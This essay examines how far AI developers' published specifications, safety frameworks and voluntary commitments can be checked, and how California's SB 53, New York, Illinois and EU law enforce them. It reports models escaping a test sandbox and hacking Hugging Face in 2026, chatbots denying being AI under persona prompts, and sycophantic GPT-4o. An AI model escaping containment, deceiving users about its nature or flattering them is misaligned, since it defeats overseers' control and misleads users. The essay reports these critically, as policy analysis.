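For the main result, each model judged its own answers. A company can't easily blame a hostile examiner if its own model rates its answers as breaking the company's rules, which is a good reason to use a judge that might seem too lenient. Ahmed and colleagues treat agreement between the document, the answers and the judge as a minimum standard, and none of the three companies fully met it.

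| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Rules for the Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The scores barely changed when the team averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, so bias toward a company's own models doesn't seem to be a large problem. But the table isn't a fair ranking, because each company's models were tested against different rules. Google's result is the least informative, since Sparrow was an earlier research chatbot and Google had never promised that its Gemini models would follow Sparrow's rules. The researchers chose many of the prompts to provoke violations, so OpenAI's score doesn't mean that about a quarter of ordinary ChatGPT answers broke the rules. The models date from 2024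 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better or fail in different ways.

### Broken rules and vague ones

Some failures are fairly clear. Under OpenAI's document, refusals should typically be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 usually complied. Claude and Gemini models did badly because their refusals were long and sometimes judgemental. They hadn't broken any promise, since the rule was OpenAI's, but the result shows that testers can use a precise rule to tell which models follow it. Testers still have to look at many refusals, because the rule includes the word "typically" and so one long refusal doesn't show that a model breaks the rule.

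Other rules are clear but badly written. Under OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, the model should avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong, and offer a disclaimer and generic safety tips instead. When a prompt described an emergency, the models Ahmed and colleagues examined explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. The answers violated the rule's wording but served its obvious purpose. A developer that trained its model to raise this score could make it less useful in an emergency.

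Other rules are so vague that hardly any answer could break them. Two reasonable readers could disagree about whether a reply to the failed student was rationally optimistic or gave false hope. If several judges, human or machine, can't agree, a low score reflects the rule's wording more than the model's behavior. To audit fairly, testers should therefore measure how often judges agree before counting breaches, and report disputed statements separately.

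A developer may be vague without being evasive, because it thinks a model with good judgement will handle surprises better than one with a long list of rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leans towards this view, and the CPR example gives it some support. But vagueness makes it harder for outsiders to show that the model has failed, and easier for the company to defend whatever the model did.

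### Will a chatbot admit to being one?

Some promises about behaviour need very little interpretation. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked directly. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of the question to six text models under 35 different system prompts (background instructions), repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per model.

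The companies that build products on a model usually write the system prompt, and users rarely see it. Its wording had a very large effect:

| System prompt | How often text models admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| A helpful assistant | Almost always, for most models |
| A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time, for most models |
| The persona, with an order never to break character | Lower still |
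| The persona, with an order never to admit to being AI | Under 1.5%, for every model |

Gausen and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to always disclose being an AI when asked. With the order to conceal it still in place, models disclosed it less than 25% of the time. The researchers counted evasive replies, such as calling the question "kinda deep", as failures, so the figures don't mean that all the other replies were lies. The tests used single questions in English and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but no models from Anthropic or Google.

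A developer with a low score here hasn't broken a declaration if it never promised disclosure. Anthropic does make such a promise in its 2026 constitution, which has a rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. This rule is much easier to test than rational optimism, although "sincerely" leaves room for argument. A user who has set up a romance with a fictional Jane may not want an honest answer, but a customer who thinks Jane works for the phone company surely does.

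The results also show that a fair test of the developer's product can mislead a user about the deployer's product. The standard chatbot will probably disclose that it is an AI when a user tests it. The same model may deny it on a customer service line because another company has written different instructions. Testers with developer access can try both versions, but they can't know which instructions a particular deployer is using.

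### Should publication be compulsory?

Ahmed and colleagues tested models from six developers but found only three documents they considered behaviour specifications, one of them for a three-year-old chatbot. An audit like theirs is impossible if a developer publishes no specification. In October 2024 Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Time magazine that frontier developers should disclose the goals and behaviour they train their models towards. A law could require developers to disclose this.

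The best reason to require companies to publish a specification is that it would let people tell a mistake from a policy. If a chatbot always recommends its maker's products, a user can't tell whether the company intended it. If a published specification permits the behaviour, the public can object to the specification, and if it forbids the behaviour, the company has something to fix. A secret instruction to favour the company or a politician would also become riskier, because employees who saw it could compare it with the published specification.

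Legal requirements could also make the documents worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far chosen to publish fairly detailed rules, but if a breach carried a fine, lawyers might cut them down to a short statement of general intentions. A penalty for every departure from the text would have applied even to the CPR answers. Detailed rules can also help people get around a model's refusals. Developers might update their documents less often if each change needed legal approval. In the United States, companies might argue that the state can't force them to publish their views on how a chatbot should talk about contested subjects.

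Outsiders can test whether a model follows the published document, but not whether the company trained it on that document. A developer could keep a second, private version. If the two differed on a common topic, such as politics, testers would probably notice. They would be much less likely to notice an instruction that applied only to a few rare situations.

Requiring companies to publish declarations, with penalties for deliberate falsehoods but not for each bad answer, would avoid some of these problems. Companies could still be vague, but regulators could limit this by asking every developer the same few concrete questions, such as whether a deployer can stop its model from disclosing that it is an AI.

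### After someone finds the error

Easy testing has mostly helped people find faults in declarations. Any programmer can find a faulty security.txt file in seconds, yet most of the files were faulty in 2024. In terms of the lying calculation, the chance of detection is high, but the loss from leaving a mistake in place is close to zero, and a stranger who notices it has little reason to complain.

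Companies sometimes change their conduct when a breach of their declarations is discovered. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to OpenAI's own specification, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The specification doesn't fully explain the withdrawal. Users disliked the flattery and would have complained even without a specification, so OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to comply.

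With ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's promise to obey robots.txt conflicted with its interests. As more sites closed their pages, keeping the promise would have given users worse answers, and OpenAI changed the promise rather than accept that. Nobody outside the company can say whether the prospect of being caught in the logs influenced the decision. But the new wording made the declaration more accurate in a narrow sense, because it was closer to what the bot did.

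That kind of accuracy is less useful to publishers than the old promise, but it still helps them. A site owner who reads that the rules "may not apply" knows to block the bot at the network level instead of relying on one line in a text file, as someone who believed the old wording might have done.

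## What must AI developers declare by law, and what follows a false declaration?

No law had required OpenAI to make its promise about robots.txt, so it could narrow that promise whenever it liked. Developers have less freedom when they write about catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest of them to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and has banned false statements about it. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Most of what a company says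 about its chatbot, such as how often it makes mistakes, therefore falls outside SB 53.

### Who the law covers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. At a million billion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach that total. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

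Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue, but only the developer has good records of how much computing a training run took. A developer that wrongly puts its model below the computing threshold publishes nothing, so there is no false statement for anyone to find. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the definitions cover.

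The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold can still be dangerous.

### The framework and the model report

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from models the developer uses internally. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they are important. This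 would look bad but would meet the requirement to publish.

A large developer must also comply with the framework it has written, which turns a declaration of intent into a legal duty. But the developer can change that duty by revising the framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer relaxes a safeguard on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March. If it waits until 31 March to publish the change, outsiders will spend more than three weeks comparing the release with rules the company has already replaced.

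A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

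Anyone can check the languages, but checking the risk results is much harder. A researcher could try to repeat a dangerous-capability test on the public model, but the developer only has to publish a summary, which may leave out the test conditions. An outside evaluator who worked on the tests might recognise a misleading summary, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from saying so. In many cases, only the developer's staff would know that the summary was misleading.

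### Reports that only the state sees

A model can be dangerous before its release, when only the developer's staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. An earlier version of the bill required developers to disclose the assessments publicly, but an amendment made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

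Confidentiality may make developers more frank, but it leaves the Office as almost the only outside reader of the summary. Rivals, journalists and rating groups can't compare it with the company's public statements. The Office can, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect a company's tests or computers, so its staff might have to detect a false summary mainly by reading it.

Developers may also redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. This requirement preserves some evidence for an investigator, but it doesn't cover the test results behind a safety claim. Unlike the American rules on added sugar, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep records that support a claim that its model is below a threshold.

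People disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an approach that trusts companies to manage risk and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Americans for Responsible Innovation counters that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

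The text of the law fits the second description better. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They are well placed to know, since one of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services, though another has joined Anthropic. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the state took a step in this direction in September 2026 with laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

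### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their framework. The ban seems to cover interviews and blog posts too, since it isn't limited to the documents the law requires.

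A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Both are required, so a sincere belief based on careless testing shouldn't be enough. Suppose a developer reports that its model is below the company's threshold for biological weapons, and six months later outside researchers get the model to do what the threshold describes. The report was wrong, but the developer can say that it used the best tests available at the time. To answer that, the attorney general would need evidence that is nearly all inside the company: how many tests it ran, how hard its staff tried to bring out the dangerous skill, and whether anyone objected to the conclusion.

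Some exception of this kind is probably necessary, because dangerous capabilities are hard to measure and even careful testers will make mistakes. But a company can then protect itself by running respectable tests and not looking much further.

### A fine of up to a million dollars

A large developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or rival with good evidence has to persuade that office to act.

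SB 53's penalty clause mentions only large developers. The law still prohibits a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for doing so. Other laws might apply.

The maximum fine was $10 million until lawmakers amended the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The developer in the earlier example gains $2 million by overstating its safeguards, so if the current $1 million maximum were its only loss, it would profit from lying even if it were certain to be caught. For the smallest companies that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

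The fine alone is unlikely to deter a profitable lie, although a court might fine a developer for several violations. A developer caught lying could lose far more than the fine if hospitals and governments stopped buying from it.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the attorney general had sought a penalty under SB 53, although outside critics had alleged breaches. The lack of cases is weak evidence of whether developers have been honest, because the law had been in force for only eleven months and an investigation could be under way in private.

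### A hack that nobody had to report

Frontier developers must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
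- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered a duty under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the OpenAI incident didn't meet the reporting threshold.

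An incident that causes no deaths, injuries or enormous damage can qualify only under the fourth category. Escaping from a sandbox gets around a developer's controls, but the state would also have needed to find deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model reports wouldn't have covered the hack either, because developers have to produce them only when they release a model. OpenAI might have had to mention the hack in a confidential summary if the testing counted as internal use.

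The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. SB 53 would apparently have let the company stay silent, though a public denial might have broken its ban on misleading statements. A developer that wants to hide an incident is therefore safer saying nothing than lying, at least if the incident falls outside the four categories.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would probably meet that definition, but an escaped model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information might not.

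According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers amended the incident rule to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This spares the Office many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which can reveal the risk of a serious accident before anyone gets hurt. From 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so readers won't be able to compare a company's safety claims with its record.

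### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that an office within the department will run the scheme and the attorney general can enforce some of the duties. A regulator that can write rules could, for example, ask every developer for the same test details.

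Illinois requires the most checking of the three states. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer may redact the audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state. State officials can ask for access, but the same grounds for redaction apply. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, may therefore see more than the officials who decide whether to sue.

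The European Union's AI Act applies to a wider range of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the Act covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

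Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they also commit to describing how a model is meant to behave. Signatories therefore give the European regulator an account of intended behaviour that is voluntary in California.

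| Law | In force | Main declarations | Deadline for serious incidents | How officials can get evidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public framework, public report on each model, confidential summaries of internal risks | 15 days | General investigative powers and court proceedings; no inspection power in the law itself | $1 million per violation |
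| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, plus a disclosure statement renewed every two years | 72 hours | Financial regulator can make and enforce rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Similar, plus a disclosure statement renewed every year | 72 hours | Can request the audit report, subject to redactions | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
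| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 | Technical documents and a training-data summary; framework and model reports from those that sign the safety chapter | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | Commission can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can ask a developer a precise question and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Evasion is harder because the developer doesn't choose the question. The Commission can itself also evaluate a model, and may ask for access to the model's source code. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $300 million. If the developer in the earlier example faced a fine that large, honesty would be the better choice once the chance of detection reached 0.6%.

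The European system gives the public less information than California's. Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and may publish only summaries, or nothing. More people see California's documents and might notice an error, but the European Commission is better equipped to prove one, though it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

### Could Washington override the states?

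President Trump's administration wants a light federal AI law to replace state rules. CSIS traces the attempts so far. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the prospect of withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override existing and future state laws.

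An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat seems to have had some effect. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, it led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation but didn't stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft "Great American AI Act" that would apply those three states' approach nationwide. By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws.

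All three states can also let developers comply by meeting any equivalent federal standard, but Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits at least as strict as its own (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would make a poor federal law. California's legislature can amend the law's definitions fairly easily, while Congress might take years to change an outdated computing threshold. A federal law that copied SB 53 and blocked stricter state rules could therefore keep SB 53's gaps in place for a long time.

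### When a voluntary statement breaks an ordinary law

SB 53 doesn't apply to a promise about privacy or a chatbot's politeness, but ordinary consumer law might. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, if it matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so a sincere mistake is less of a defence than under SB 53.

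In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. Anyone with a collection of human and AI essays could have found the same problem. A claim about tests on an unreleased model is much harder to check, and showing that the claim influenced consumers may be harder too, because few of them read system cards. The case would be simpler if a company falsely stated on a sales page that it never trains on customers' conversations.

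The FTC is more useful as a backstop because it can compel a company to produce documents and testimony before it has proved anything. In October 2026 it confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

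These demands give investigators access to the kind of internal record that an outside reader of a system card never sees, though they aren't findings that either company deceived anyone. The FTC's main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

Securities law protects investors, and the sums involved can be much larger. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the document contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses, generally without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Investors can also sue over a false statement made elsewhere, such as in a blog post or interview, but they must show that the company lied or was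 reckless. Investors can therefore enforce securities law themselves, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to a single official.

An investor still has to show that the falsehood mattered to the investment. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support most legal claims, but "Our model did not reach the threshold at which we would stop selling it" is specific and clearly bears on revenue. Adding "we believe" gives the company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion.

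Both kinds of law depend on a connection between the statement and the person it misled. If a developer lies about its biosecurity tests, the people harmed as a result may be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

Any penalty for false statements also gives lawyers a reason to delete true ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on false statements encourages AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially when their views differ from prevailing opinion. Suppose an executive privately thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's next model could help someone make a weapon. Saying nothing is safer than giving that figure in an interview, which would bring little commercial benefit and could start an argument about whether the figure was misleading.

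Some evidence from financial disclosure supports this concern. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they include meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology firms issued more forecasts after this change. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that firms tended to disclose less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. Financial forecasts aren't safety claims, and shareholder lawsuits can cost far more than SB 53's fine, so the effect on AI developers may be smaller.

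The objection is weaker for statements that companies have to make. A large developer can't leave its risk assessments out of a model report, and it can defend an honest estimate as reasonable. SB 53 also didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from disclosing their breakouts in the summer of 2026, although nobody outside the companies knows what their lawyers took out.

Companies will more likely publish the required statements in vaguer language. A developer could write that its model solved 41% of a set of virology problems after 20 attempts at each, compared with 60% for experts. It could instead write that testing "did not indicate" that the model had reached the threshold. A critic could challenge every number in the first statement but would struggle to prove the second false. Since SB 53 requires only summaries, either statement could comply.

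Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report specific details, such as the score, the number of attempts and the safeguards active during the test. A company would then risk a penalty for leaving these out. The good-faith exception would still protect it if careful testing produced the wrong answer.

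## Have frontier AI companies kept to their own safety frameworks?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frontier safety frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks themselves, and most began as voluntary promises. The earliest date from 2023, which is long enough ago to compare what companies promised with what they did. It is harder to tell whether a framework changed a company's behavior, because a cautious company might have taken the same steps without one, and companies that don't want to be constrained can write frameworks that add no constraints.

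A frontier safety framework is a conditional promise, and it usually works like this:

1. The developer names a *capability threshold*, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.
2. It *tests* each new model to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold.
3. If the model has crossed it, or may have, the developer applies the *safeguards* that the framework lists.
4. Senior staff *decide* whether those safeguards are good enough to release the model or to go on training it.

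A company can break its promise at any of these steps. It can also evade the promise without breaking it, by raising the threshold before it has a model strong enough to reach it, running a test that misses the capability, or interpreting its list of safeguards narrowly. Outsiders see only the released model and the company's own account of everything else, so most attempts to score the companies have measured how much they publish, which is easier to assess.

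### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report problems, marking AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

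Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording. A company got the point for an item only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, then settled the rest with their colleagues. Random yes-or-no scoring would produce about 50% agreement, so 76% is respectable but not high. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

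| Company | Share of the 30 items with public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. (Adobe's true score is probably 50%, because the averages in the paper don't add up otherwise.)

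The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

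These scores are based on public evidence, so they may not reflect what the companies actually did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A zero for weight security could therefore mean that a company's security is weak or that it is sensibly keeping the details secret. A zero for rewards is harder to excuse, because people need to know about a reward scheme before they will send in reports.

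Some of the high scores are also misleading. Marking AI-generated images and sound scored 92%, largely because companies that make neither got full marks automatically. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited a constructive step even if the company did something else that contradicted it.

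The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before 2023. The pattern of scores suggests that much of the good behaviour predated the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had over fifteen months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

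The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations.

### Seoul, and two sets of grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

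Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul promise had published one by March 2025. The promise probably helped, because only a handful of companies had a framework before the summit, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the month of the deadline. But some of the frameworks were thin. xAI's was a draft that applied to unspecified future models. xAI said it would finish it within three months and took about six.

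Measures differ on whether companies became more open after that. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grew out of work at Stanford, scores developers on 100 items covering the resources used to build a model, the model's properties and its use in society. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall comes from new questions and newly added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But scores also fell sharply for some companies already in the index, such as Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31.

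The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, moved the other way. It asks a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ | D− | F |
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− | D | D |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

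Both trends could be real, because a company can publish a longer account of its safety plans while disclosing less about its training data and computing. The safety grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a better grade may reflect better documentation. Companies that expect the panel to look for a safety framework have a reason to write one.

There is some evidence that such rankings are useful to outsiders. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an older index of how technology companies treat users' rights. The study drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. This is weaker evidence of what the ranked companies did next.

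### When a threshold led to a safeguard

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is probably the best-known case of a company taking an expensive precaution because of its framework. One threshold in the framework was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections its framework calls AI Safety Level 3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

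The new protections included filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. An experimental version of the filters that Anthropic described earlier that year added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. Such filters also sometimes block harmless questions from biologists, who can then switch to a competitor.

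Anthropic had reasons to act besides its framework. If its chatbot helped someone make a weapon, the company would face lawsuits and lose customers whether or not it had a framework. OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, also without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Both companies had frameworks, which may have prompted these decisions, but fear of the same disaster would explain them equally well.

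A less flattering detail is better evidence that the framework mattered. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Critics objected, fairly, that Anthropic had weakened the promise just before it took effect. But a company that planned to ignore its framework would have had no need to edit it. Anthropic seems to have treated the text as binding and changed the part it couldn't or didn't want to meet.

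The framework probably affected timing most. It required the filters to be ready when a model might have crossed the threshold, whereas a company acting on general caution could have released the model first and added filters after someone demonstrated a problem.

Even so, the safeguard was incomplete from its first month, when the gap on contractor platforms described earlier began. A commentary on the report that disclosed the gap, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic then raised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Until Anthropic closed the gap, its public statement that it had activated the protections was broadly true for customers but not for those platforms.

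Frameworks can also prompt work before any threshold requires it. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might act against the company's wishes, and described it as practice for obligations that its framework might impose later. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published METR's independent review alongside its internal one. No customer had asked for the report, and Anthropic gave the framework as its reason for writing it, so the framework looks like a fairly direct cause of this extra reporting, though it did not lead to a change to a model.

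### Documents that came late

Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it kept that promise for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a way that defeated most of its purpose. It released the model to paying users on 25 March 2025 and to free users within days, but published no model card until 16 April. The first card was short, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google said that the release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

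Google's distinction between experimental and general releases makes some sense inside a company, where engineers may still be changing the model every week, but less to the public, because an experimental model with millions of users can do as much harm as a finished one. The commitments didn't define "public release", so Google could use the definition that suited it.

xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, then published the card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

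Google would probably have written the card without the promise. Its researchers helped invent the model card several years before the White House asked for anything, and the company had already published many. The promise could have added a deadline, but on this occasion it didn't. SB 53 has since closed some of this gap by requiring a report by the day of release.

### Promises rewritten before they applied

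OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

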